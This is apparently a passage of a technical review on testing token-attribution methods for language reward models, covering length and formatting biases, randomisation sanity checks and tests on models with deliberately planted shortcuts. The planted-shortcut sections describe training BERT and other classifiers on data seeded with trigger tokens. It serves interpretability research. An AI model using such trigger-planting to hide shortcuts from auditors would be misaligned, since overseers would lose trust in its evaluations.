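In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict, from the internal states of language models writing one-sentence summaries, how many tokens the model had generated so far. Using the attention output of the second layer of Llama-2-7B, the network explained 95% to 99% of the variance in that number, depending on the prompt. When they scaled a few of the units most closely related to length, the summaries became longer or shorter, so the model was using at least some of this information. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that a linear formula can also estimate how many tokens a language model has yet to write. Both results are about models that generate text, though many reward models start from such models.

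Fein and colleagues ran the closest test on reward models. They took the last token's final state for concise and verbose versions of correct mathematical solutions, which averaged 171 and 477 words, and computed the average difference between the two groups. They then removed the direction of that difference from the states of an older reward model based on DeBERTa. On a separate benchmark, the rank correlation between its rewards and response length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The final state therefore contained something related to length that affected the score. This could have been the number of tokens or the wordy style, since the rewrites changed both.

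Token maps may assign this effect to the wrong tokens, but that is still a hypothesis. If a model measured length as in the 1/t construction, a gradient method might credit the marker at the start of the text or the token at the end rather than the 200 tokens that made the response longer. Some maps of reward models give the final token a large share of the credit, but that token also marks the response as complete, so its share isn't evidence of a length effect.

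*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proves that a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, can miss the effect of position. This method passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. The paper's example is a two-token attention model whose output depends only on the tokens' positions, yet the standard rules give both tokens a score of zero. The paper's remedy treats each input as a token together with its position and gives the position its own share. In tests on Llama 3 with multiple-choice questions, the positional shares alone identified important tokens slightly better than the standard method.

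This approach could in principle recover a length effect that comes from positional encoding, but Bakish and colleagues add the positional and ordinary shares into one score per token and count only positive contributions. For a reward model, it would be better to keep the positional shares separate, retain their signs, and compare their totals between A and B. The method could still miss a length effect in a model that counted tokens through attention alone.

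### Formatting, tone and verbosity

A shortcut can be localised in a few identifiable tokens or distributed across many tokens that each have a small effect. Length is a distributed shortcut, but formatting is often localised, because bold markers, headings and bullets are tokens that an attribution map can highlight.

Measuring the effect of these tokens is harder than highlighting them. Suppose the example model also adds 0.3 for a bold phrase and subtracts 0.1 for a stray bold marker. Ignoring the 0.01 per token, deleting either marker alone lowers the reward by 0.4, because the phrase is no longer bold and the remaining marker is stray. The two effects add up to 0.8, though the bold phrase adds only 0.3. Deleting both markers together lowers the reward by 0.3, the correct amount.

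The same problem arises with other formatting. Without its marker, a heading becomes a sentence fragment in the running text, and a bullet point without its line break merges with the previous one. *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text* (2023) reports that a model for detecting machine-written text became less accurate when its developers removed punctuation. Because integrated gradients also gave large shares to clauses and repeated verbs in some samples, the paper attributes the loss to damaged sentence structure rather than a reliance on punctuation itself. *TabSHAP* avoids such damage by removing entire fields, since deleting only the "5" from "Age: 50" would leave a false age of 0. For formatting, the equivalent is to remove both bold markers around a phrase or turn an entire list into prose.

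The effect of formatting on the reward can also be spread across many tokens. If a response has 40 bullet points that each add 0.02 to the reward, together they add 0.8, more than the correct answer does, but no single bullet stands out.

When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. An attribution map could highlight that phrase as readily as it highlights formatting. But if the model prefers confident answers, a response may win because it lacks such a phrase. Its map can't highlight missing words, so the effect shows up only when the response is compared with a hedged version.

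Verbosity combines the number of tokens with the choice of words. *CoLD* (2025), a method for correcting process reward models in mathematics, treats the two separately by subtracting a penalty proportional to the number of tokens and training a second module to estimate the reward that comes from features such as redundant phrases and wordy transitions. In the example, suppose that half of B's 2-point advantage came from 20 stock transitions worth 0.05 each. Replacing each transition as a unit would detect that 1 point but miss the other, which depends only on the number of tokens.

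### Recovering the length effect

The simplest remedy is to add up the shares for each class of token. With deletion, the ordinary tokens total 0.99 in A and 3.00 in B, and the answer token contributes 0.51 in A. The difference between the responses (B minus A) is therefore +2.01 from ordinary tokens and −0.51 from the answer. This comparison requires signed shares in units of reward. If software rescales each map so that its shares add up to 1, A and B have the same total and the effect disappears.

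*LaSeR* (2025) gives a real example of many small terms adding up to a length effect. It examines an implicit reward, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that a trained model and a reference model give to the same text, which can be written as a sum over tokens. For 32 solutions to one competition problem, the running total rose with the number of tokens, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher rewards. This reward already consists of token terms, so it needs no attribution method. A reward head's score isn't a sum of token terms, so the shares that an attribution method assigns to each token contain errors.

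Random errors mostly cancel in the total. If each share in B had an independent error of about 0.02, a single token's 0.01 would be undetectable, but the error in the total would be only about 0.02 × √300 ≈ 0.35, compared with a true total of 3.0. Systematic errors distort the total more because they add up. If every deletion also lowered the reward by 0.02 because it damaged the grammar, the total would be 6 points too high. Deleting 20 sentences of 15 tokens each instead would reduce that error to 0.4 if each deletion did the same damage, and the length effect would still total 3.0.

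Another remedy is to compute both the deletion and replacement scores for each token and subtract the second from the first. In the example, the difference is 0.01 for every token, including the answer token (0.51 − 0.50), and these differences sum to the length term. In a real model, the difference would also include damage from the deletion and any effect of the neutral token.

Another method is to block attention to a token. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared this with random replacement for explaining next-token predictions and found little difference on Mistral 7B, but did not examine length. For a reward model, a difference between the two methods might show how the model measures length. Blocking a token would remove it from the count if the model counts tokens through attention, but not if the model uses positions directly, because the later tokens keep their positions.

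The most direct remedy is to compare whole responses. Changing the length and the answer independently gives four scores in the example:

| | 100 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer present | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct answer absent | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The extra 200 tokens add 2 points in both rows, and A's answer scores 0.5 higher than B's in both columns. Lengthening A to 300 tokens would make it beat B by 0.5, which confirms that length decided the original comparison. This test doesn't require attributing shares of the reward to individual tokens, but it works only if the extra tokens add no content that the model rewards for other reasons.

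*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) fits a regression to many pairs of existing responses. It predicts the log odds that a reward model picks a candidate as β₀ + β₁ × (difference in tokens), so β₀ gives the log odds at equal length. On a task about utilitarian ethics, β₁ was between 0.07 and 0.14 for all the models, so ten extra tokens multiplied the odds by about 2 to 4. Yet the estimated accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of the original accuracy. A model can therefore have a clear preference for longer candidates that barely affects its accuracy on a particular dataset. The regression doesn't distinguish between a reward for the additional tokens themselves and a reward for what those tokens contribute to the answer.

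## Randomisation and invariance checks on attribution methods

Some attribution methods produce token maps that hardly depend on the model. This is a more serious failure than missing a preference for length, because a map that misses length may still describe other things the reward model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that replace the trained model with one that has learned nothing useful and check whether the map changes. The paper applied both tests to image classifiers, so they need to be adapted for reward models.

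### Randomising the weights

In the first test, the experimenter computes a map for the trained model, resets the model's weights to random values, and computes a second map for the same input. If the maps are alike, the method isn't showing what the model learned, because the randomised model has learned nothing.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised a trained network's weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they reset the layer nearest the output, then each layer below it in turn until every layer was random, and computed a new attribution map at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They also reset one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

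They measured the similarity between two maps in three ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the scores in the maps. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure for images, compares the averages, variances and covariance of matching patches. The third measure, also for images, correlates histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each map.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports the rank correlation both with signs and on absolute values, and the choice can change whether a method passes. Suppose a method gives four tokens the shares 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and 0 on the trained model and −0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 on a randomised one. The rank correlation is 1 on absolute values, because they are in the same order, but −0.8 with signs.

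The plain gradient and GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from gradients at the last convolutional layer, both changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, failed because it gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed.

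With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the absolute rank correlation stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

### Retraining on permuted labels

The second test shuffles the images' labels, so that nothing in an image predicts its label. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on such data until the networks got more than 95% of the training labels right, which is possible only by memorising them. On new images, the networks did no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues then compared these networks' attribution maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

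Gradients changed substantially again. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. The integrated gradients maps changed mainly in sign and still showed the digit clearly. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input can produce a digit-shaped map even when the gradients are random, because the background pixels of a digit image are zero and so is their product with any gradient. Convolution has a similar effect. In a one-layer network that Adebayo and colleagues analyse, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the map traces edges even if the filter is random. An ordinary edge detector,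 which involves no model, produces very similar pictures. People find these maps convincing because they expect a good classifier to rely on the edges of an object.

### Results on text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the tests on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used integrated gradients with and without the factor (eᵢ − êᵢ), the difference between a token's embedding and the baseline. On images, removing the corresponding factor roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps. On text, the factor made little difference. The median cosine similarity was close to zero for both versions once the classification layer was randomised, and the maps also changed when the labels were random.

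Their explanation is that a text map adds up hundreds of terms for each token, one per entry of the embedding, and that positive and negative terms cancel, so the input leaves no visible outline. The evidence is limited to ten randomisations per layer and a check on ten inputs. The explanation also applies only to signed scores. If the gradient's entries are random and independent, the typical size of a token's total grows with the length of eᵢ − êᵢ, so tokens far from the baseline will tend to have large absolute scores under any model. Some methods for reward models, including the standard version of Wu and colleagues' method, discard the sign and would need separate tests.

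Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity, the mismatch between a map and the change in output under small perturbations. On BERT, it stayed low or even fell after randomisation. A map can describe a random model accurately, so a low infidelity score is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

### What a failure proves

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result may be due to the task rather than the method. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map of the trained model highlights the digit, but a random network may also respond to it. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the model learns and which images the experimenter tests it on.

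Their modified test compares the random model M′ with models Mₜ trained on several tasks t. It averages the differences between the maps S, weighted by how likely each task is given the image x:

Σₜ [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ] · P(t | x).

Using only natural tasks would reproduce the original test, so Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which a trained model should depend on different parts of the image than a random model does. In one task, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on such pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps highlighted only the relevant photograph, while the maps of the pretrained network without fine-tuning and of a random network covered both. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this test. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend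 on the model, but conclude that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

The results of these checks also depend on the model's architecture. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, scored four methods by how visibly their maps changed when the weights were randomised. All four scored 7 on one detector and 5 on another. On a third, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5. The detector with the best scores has no ReLU units. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients only at ReLU units, so on that detector it is the same as the plain gradient. Many current language models don't use ReLU either, so the method's best-known failure is largely irrelevant to them.

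Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test can rank methods in the wrong order. They blurred the image patches that each attribution map scored highest and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, which do badly in the randomisation test, clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this measure.

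Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map, not to rank the methods that pass, for two reasons. First, SSIM contains the covariance of the maps from before and after randomisation, which is zero on average if one map is independent noise, so a method that returned noise would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps gradient-based methods in the test. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to an input feature, nothing above them can, and a faithful map should give that feature zero both before and after randomisation. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one network, its outputs still correlated with the original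 ones.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test with two new versions. The first averages each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the input to reduce noise before the comparison. This reduced the largest gap in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explained only a small part of the gap. The second drops the pairwise comparison and measures how much the entropy of the map's scores rises once every layer is random. By that measure, no method was consistently best across four combinations of image data and network.

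Researchers still use these tests, though the recent examples that are easy to find don't involve large language models. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies cascading randomisation to image classifiers and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' critique. When all layers of one network were random, its output no longer depended on the image regions that LIME and a version of SHAP remove, so both methods produced constant maps. They pass the test only because the paper counts a constant map as having zero similarity. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes. It measures how often a network's decision changes when the location with the highest attribution is perturbed, rather than comparing maps. For one type of encoder, the decision changed only about 1.7 times as often with trained weights as with random ones, compared with 3.5 times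 or more for the others. The paper concludes that part of that encoder's saliency comes from its architecture.

### Versions for reward models

Developers build a reward model by attaching a reward head with random weights to a pretrained language model, then training both on preference pairs. An experimenter can undo these steps separately, which allows more informative comparisons than one with a fully random network.

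| Comparison model | What it shares with the real reward model | What a similar map would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network with a random head | Everything below the head | The map doesn't depend on which direction in the final state the model rewards |
| Pretrained network with an untrained head | Architecture and pretraining | The map doesn't depend on preference training |
| Reward model trained on shuffled labels | Architecture, pretraining, and the texts in the preference data | The map doesn't depend on which responses people preferred |

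No one appears to have published this full set of comparisons on a language reward model. Michaud and colleagues, who made the early maps of learned rewards in games, cite the finding that gradients pass the tests but didn't run them on their own networks. The expected result of each comparison therefore has to be partly derived.

Much of the result of the random-head comparison follows from linearity in the head's weights, w. If deleting token i changes the final hidden state by a vector gᵢ, the token's share of the reward is w·gᵢ. A random head w′ changes the share to w′·gᵢ. When the entries of w′ are equally likely to be positive or negative, −w′ is as likely as w′ and reverses every sign in the map, so the correlation with the original signed map averages zero over many random heads. The same holds for gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values, because their shares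 are also linear in w, so passing this comparison is not evidence in favour of any of these methods.

Absolute values can still match because the typical size of w′·gᵢ is proportional to the length of gᵢ. A token whose deletion moves the final state ten times as far as another's will usually have the larger share under any head. A map without signs may therefore show mainly which tokens affect the final state, whether or not the reward depends on that effect. The attention weights that Chan and colleagues use fail the check because the network computes them before it applies the head, so they are the same for every w′.

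Random heads are more useful as a baseline for totals. In the earlier example with 100 and 300 tokens, ordinary tokens contributed 2.01 more to the longer response than to the shorter one. Suppose we repeated the calculation with 1,000 random heads, scaled to the length of w, and the differences averaged zero. If their standard deviation were 1.5, the trained head's length effect would be unremarkable for a random direction in the hidden state. If it were 0.3, the effect would be far larger than expected by chance. Using 1,000 heads takes little extra compute, since the hidden states for the response and its deletions are the same for all of them.

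The second comparison should use the same random head on the pretrained network and on the trained one, so that any difference between the maps comes from what preference training did to the layers below the head. Moon and colleagues found that language models already represent the number of tokens they have generated. A pretrained network with an untrained head could therefore give scores that rise or fall with length before any preference training. The comparison could also help explain why the token that ends the response receives so much attribution in the maps by Koo and colleagues. They suspect that the training is responsible, but skip connections carry that token's embedding straight to the position where the head reads the state, so the token may receive a large share in an untrained model too.

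To shuffle preference labels, the experimenter swaps chosen and rejected in each pair with probability one half. The longer response then wins half the time on average, so neither length nor any other feature predicts the label. Swapping every label would not work because it would teach the model the opposite preferences, and an attribution map of absolute values could look the same as before.

The amount of training also affects this test. A reward model that sees each randomly labelled pair only once has nothing to learn and does best by scoring both responses equally, which gives an average loss of 0.693. Its shares will be close to zero, and a rank correlation with them measures mostly noise, so the experimenter should compare the sizes of the shares as well as their order. Training for many passes until the model has memorised the labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did with images, gives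 large reward differences and a more demanding comparison. In either case, the maps should come from pairs outside the training data.

Binder and colleagues' point about skip connections applies to all tests that randomise only some layers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, so resetting one layer leaves the rest of the sum in place. Before concluding from a stable map that the method is faulty, one should check how much the rewards changed, for instance by correlating the reward differences of a few hundred pairs before and after randomisation.

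### Changes that should not alter the map

The randomisation tests detect maps that stay the same when they should change. A map of a reward model's preferences should, however, stay the same when a change to the model doesn't affect those preferences. The simplest such change is the prompt-only shift C(x), which cancels in the difference D between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. One test of a method is to add an arbitrary function of the prompt to the score, such as 0.05 for every word in the prompt, and check that every share in the recomputed map of D is unchanged.

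Attention weights multiplied by the reward fail this test, because the offset changes every token's share. Checking the total would not reveal the failure, since the shares for the two responses still add up to D. Removal methods can also fail if the software removes words from the prompt as well as the response. C(x) then changes with each removal, and it cancels only if the software removes the same prompt words for both responses.

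A wider class of harmless changes comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent collects rewards over many steps. Michaud and colleagues point to potential shaping, which replaces the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ can be any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Shaping can change every individual reward without changing the best policy.

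For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, each new token is an action, and γ is usually 1. Over a whole response, the Φ terms of neighbouring steps cancel. If Φ is zero for all finished responses, the total reward changes by −Φ(x), a shift that depends only on the prompt. An ordinary reward model scores only finished responses, so shaping can change its scores only by this shift. Potential shaping is therefore mainly a problem for attribution maps of rewards given per token or per step.

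Potential-based shaping can look like a preference for length in a map of per-token rewards. Suppose the potential Φ is 0.01 times the number of response tokens so far, and zero once the response is finished. Each ordinary token then earns an extra 0.01, and the token that ends a response with 300 ordinary tokens loses 3.00. The map would show 300 small bonuses and one large penalty, but they total zero, so the shaping doesn't make the best policy write longer responses. Adding up the per-token rewards shows this only if the sum includes the final token.

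Without the score display, Michaud and colleagues' Seaquest network made noisy predictions, but a policy trained on them still earned 540 points of true reward, 58% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned without the display. With the display, the policy trained on the network's predictions earned 712 points, 41% of what the policy trained on the true reward earned. But a tiny change in output matters if it swaps the best and second-best options. Michaud and colleagues suggest that better methods could start from EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions that ignores shaping and rescaling.

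Rescaling rewards leaves the winner of best-of-n sampling unchanged, but in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β.

### Why passing is not enough

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, calls sensitivity to the model's weights a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the same of both randomisation tests. A bad method can easily pass. For example, moving every token's share in a faithful map to the next token produces a map that depends on the weights and labels exactly as much as the original but credits the wrong words. The replacement maps from the length example can also pass every test here because they respond to the model's reward for a correct answer, yet they assign no share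 to the 200 extra tokens that decided the comparison.

Methods that pass these checks can also produce different maps. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift predicted changes in the network's decisions about equally well but highlighted different kinds of features. Choosing between such maps requires either cases where the right answer is known or a direct test of the claim drawn from a map.

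Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers carry out such direct tests. They looked at saliency maps of agents that play video games, so the maps explain policies, not rewards. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims based on maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further experiment.

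Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim as a prediction with three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and how it behaves as a result. They test the prediction by changing the state of the game, not just the pixels. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break a wall of bricks, saliency maps often highlight a gap in the wall, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim for gaps. If so, a gap elsewhere in the wall should be about as salient. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the gap's saliency depended strongly on its position, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the saliency.

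In Amidar, a maze game, the score display was nearly always salient, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the display's saliency followed almost the same pattern over time in each case. The display did affect the agent, as the saliency map suggested, but the map didn't show which changes to the score would matter. Enemies close to the player also looked more salient, yet moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency, with correlations of at most 0.063 in absolute value.

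The same procedure can test a claim about a reward model. Suppose a map of the long answer about autumn leaves gives large shares to the markers around a bold phrase, and someone concludes that the model rewards bold text. If so, the reward should stay about the same when the bold moves to another phrase of similar importance, and bold text should also raise the reward of answers to other prompts. If the reward falls when the bold moves, the model may instead be responding to that particular phrase. The edit must change only the bold. A rewrite that also added a new fact would be a "fat-hand" intervention, the term Atrey and colleagues use for interventions that unintentionally change other relevant things.

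## Testing attribution methods on models with planted shortcuts

Attribution maps of an ordinary reward model can't be checked against a known correct answer, because nobody knows exactly what the model has learned. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a shortcut. They add a rule to the training data, train a model on the data, and confirm that the model uses the rule. A faithful map should then highlight the parts of the input that the rule depends on. Bastings and colleagues developed this test for text classifiers.

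### The six-step protocol

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a word that decides the label.
2. Add synthetic examples that follow the shortcut to a real training set, and build a test set in which every example follows it.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same architecture on the original data. Both should do about equally well on the original test set.
4. Check that the model trained on the mixed data relies on the shortcut.
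5. Have each attribution method rank the tokens in the synthetic test examples.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the shortcut tokens.

The shortcuts use invented tokens that don't occur in the original data. In the single-token shortcut, the token X means label 0 and the token Y means label 1. In the token-in-context shortcut, X and Y have these meanings only if a third invented token is also present. In the ordered-pair shortcut, X and Y both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. The two-token versions imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" alone means little. Film review classifiers are known to exploit such ratings.

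To make a synthetic example, Bastings and colleagues copied a real one, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule. These examples made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single invented tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label.

They applied the three shortcuts to short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, on each of the nine resulting training sets. Every model with a planted shortcut got at least 99.7% of the synthetic test examples right, while models trained on the original data got 50%, which shows that nothing else in those examples predicts the label. On the original test sets, the planted shortcuts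 lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so ordinary testing would have given little reason to suspect them.

Precision at k and mean rank measure how well a method ranks the shortcut's tokens. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to read, on average, to find all the shortcut's tokens. If the shortcut is an ordered pair of tokens and they rank 1st and 40th, precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank is 40.

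### Which methods found the shortcuts

The table shows precision averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. A random ranking scores 0.1 or less.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, mean of its entries | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.82 |
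| Integrated gradients, baseline of mask tokens (BERT) or unknown-word tokens (LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME with 3,000 samples, unknown-word token as replacement | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT is the second worst for the LSTM, so a method's performance on one architecture doesn't reliably predict its performance on another. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy.

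The setting with the largest effect is how the user turns a token's gradient vector into one score. The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures the gradient's size. When the user takes the mean instead, positive and negative entries cancel, and BERT's precision falls from 0.98 to 0.42. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which used the mean, found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time.

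The precision of integrated gradients on BERT ranged from 0.36 to 0.65, depending on the baseline. Explaining the predicted probability instead of the logit (the model's output before the sigmoid) lowered the best of these scores from 0.65 to 0.43. The other gradient methods hardly changed, because the gradient of σ(f) is σ′(f) times the gradient of f, and multiplying every token's score by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. Integrated gradients, however, sums gradients from many points, and the points where the model is undecided dominate the sum because σ′(f) is largest there. In a reward model, the difference in reward D corresponds to the logit and the preference probability σ(D) to the predicted probability, so this result favours attributing D rather than σ(D).

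Increasing the number of points on the path from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. LIME gained more from extra computation. Its average precision on BERT rose from 0.68 with 100 samples to 0.82 with 1,000.

A method that found a simple shortcut could still fail on a slightly harder one. On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single token every time in all three datasets. For the token-in-context shortcut in full film reviews, its precision was 0.35 and its mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 for a random ordering. Most methods also did worse on longer texts, which is a concern for reward models because their inputs are often hundreds of tokens long.

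The gradient norm's high score on BERT is limited evidence for work on reward models. The norm has no sign, so it cannot show whether a token raises or lowers the reward. Bastings and colleagues also did not compute attribution maps for the models without a shortcut, which they used only to check accuracy. A method that always highlights unusual tokens would therefore score well in their test, even if it also highlighted those tokens in a model that ignores them. All the results come from a single training run per model.

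### Shortcuts that the user doesn't know about

Unlike Bastings and colleagues, someone inspecting an unfamiliar model doesn't know which tokens to look up in each ranking. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this harder case with image classifiers in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues added an artefact (a hospital tag, a vertical stripe or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to that class and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% of these predictions switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for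 every artefact and class.

They then used SSIM, the image similarity measure from the randomisation checks, to compare attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the artefact. They treated values of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and values above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for images with the hospital tag.

| Method | Bone age, model uses tag | Bone age, model ignores tag | Dog breeds, model uses tag | Dog breeds, model ignores tag |
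|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but often also when the model ignored it. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of normal models were even closer to the ideal map than those of spurious models. Someone who saw only a normal model's map could easily conclude that the model relied on the tag. A planted-shortcut test therefore needs a control model, and a method's score on the control matters as much as its score on the model with the shortcut.

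Blur was much harder to detect. Even for models that relied on it, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and datasets. Response length, unlike a blurred background, has no specific location for a map to highlight.

Adebayo and colleagues simulated a user who doesn't know about the artefact by comparing the maps of spurious and normal models on images without it. High similarity would mean that nothing in the maps could alert the user. They conclude that the methods don't expose an unknown shortcut, but their results are less clear. For the bone-age models and the tag, similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods, which is weak by their own scale. The maps did differ, but to know whether the shortcut was the reason, one would need to know how similar the maps of two normal models are.

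More direct evidence comes from a study in which 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before, and only some knew about the possible artefacts. Without any explanation, the median rating of the spurious model was 4. SmoothGrad maps lowered it to 3, the midpoint of the scale, whether or not participants knew about the artefacts.

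The median was 2 only for participants who knew about the artefacts and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user defines with example images. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. But it can't test a concept that nobody has thought of, and it failed to detect blur even when the researchers supplied examples.

### Does the reply answer the objection?

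Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared between types of explanation. In one of their examples, a perfect map scored 1.000 for similarity to the planted artefact and pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues, in contrast, report values close to zero for pairs of random images. The measure apparently depends heavily on details such as how the maps are scaled, so comparing the columns of the table above is safer than interpreting any single value.

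Cardozo and colleagues replace the human user with a detector, a second network that classifies a single explanation as coming from a spurious or a clean model. For each artefact, they trained 100 models of each kind, used explanations from 70 of each to train the detector, and tested it on the remaining 30. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy on those unseen models, so 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing, means it found no useful information.

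The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of spurious and clean models, the lowest possible cross-entropy loss for the detector, measured in bits, is

1 − D_JS,

where D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions of explanations. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because their detectors were rarely good enough for the loss to be a reliable estimate.

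Cardozo and colleagues used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and planted an artefact in the images, which was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. Integrated gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 on one collection and 0.99 to 1.00 on the other. In the second collection, the detector was almost always right even on images that lacked the artefact and belonged to classes it had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that no person could see anything suspicious in the attribution maps for those images.

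This answers the claim that attribution maps contain no trace of an unknown shortcut, but it doesn't help a user find one. The detector learned from 140 models labelled as spurious or clean for the same artefact it was later tested on. Anyone who could assemble such a collection would already know the artefact. The detector may also recognise some side effect of training on altered images rather than the shortcut itself. A fairer test would be to train it on models with the square or the stripe and test it on models with noise.

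A detector that is accurate on equal numbers of spurious and clean models can still raise mostly false alarms when shortcuts are rare. Suppose it correctly classifies 80% of spurious models and 80% of clean ones, and 10 of 100 models have the shortcut. It will flag 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 clean models, so 18 of its 26 alarms will be false.

### Tests on newer language models

Most recent evaluations of attribution on decoder language models, which read left to right like most current reward models, don't use planted shortcuts. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for example, sets the embeddings of highly ranked tokens to zero in models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and measures how far the probability of the correct next word falls. *ICE* (2026) finds that faithfulness scores from such tests depend on the combination of model, language, dataset and type of edit, so they can't replace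 checking attributions against a known shortcut.

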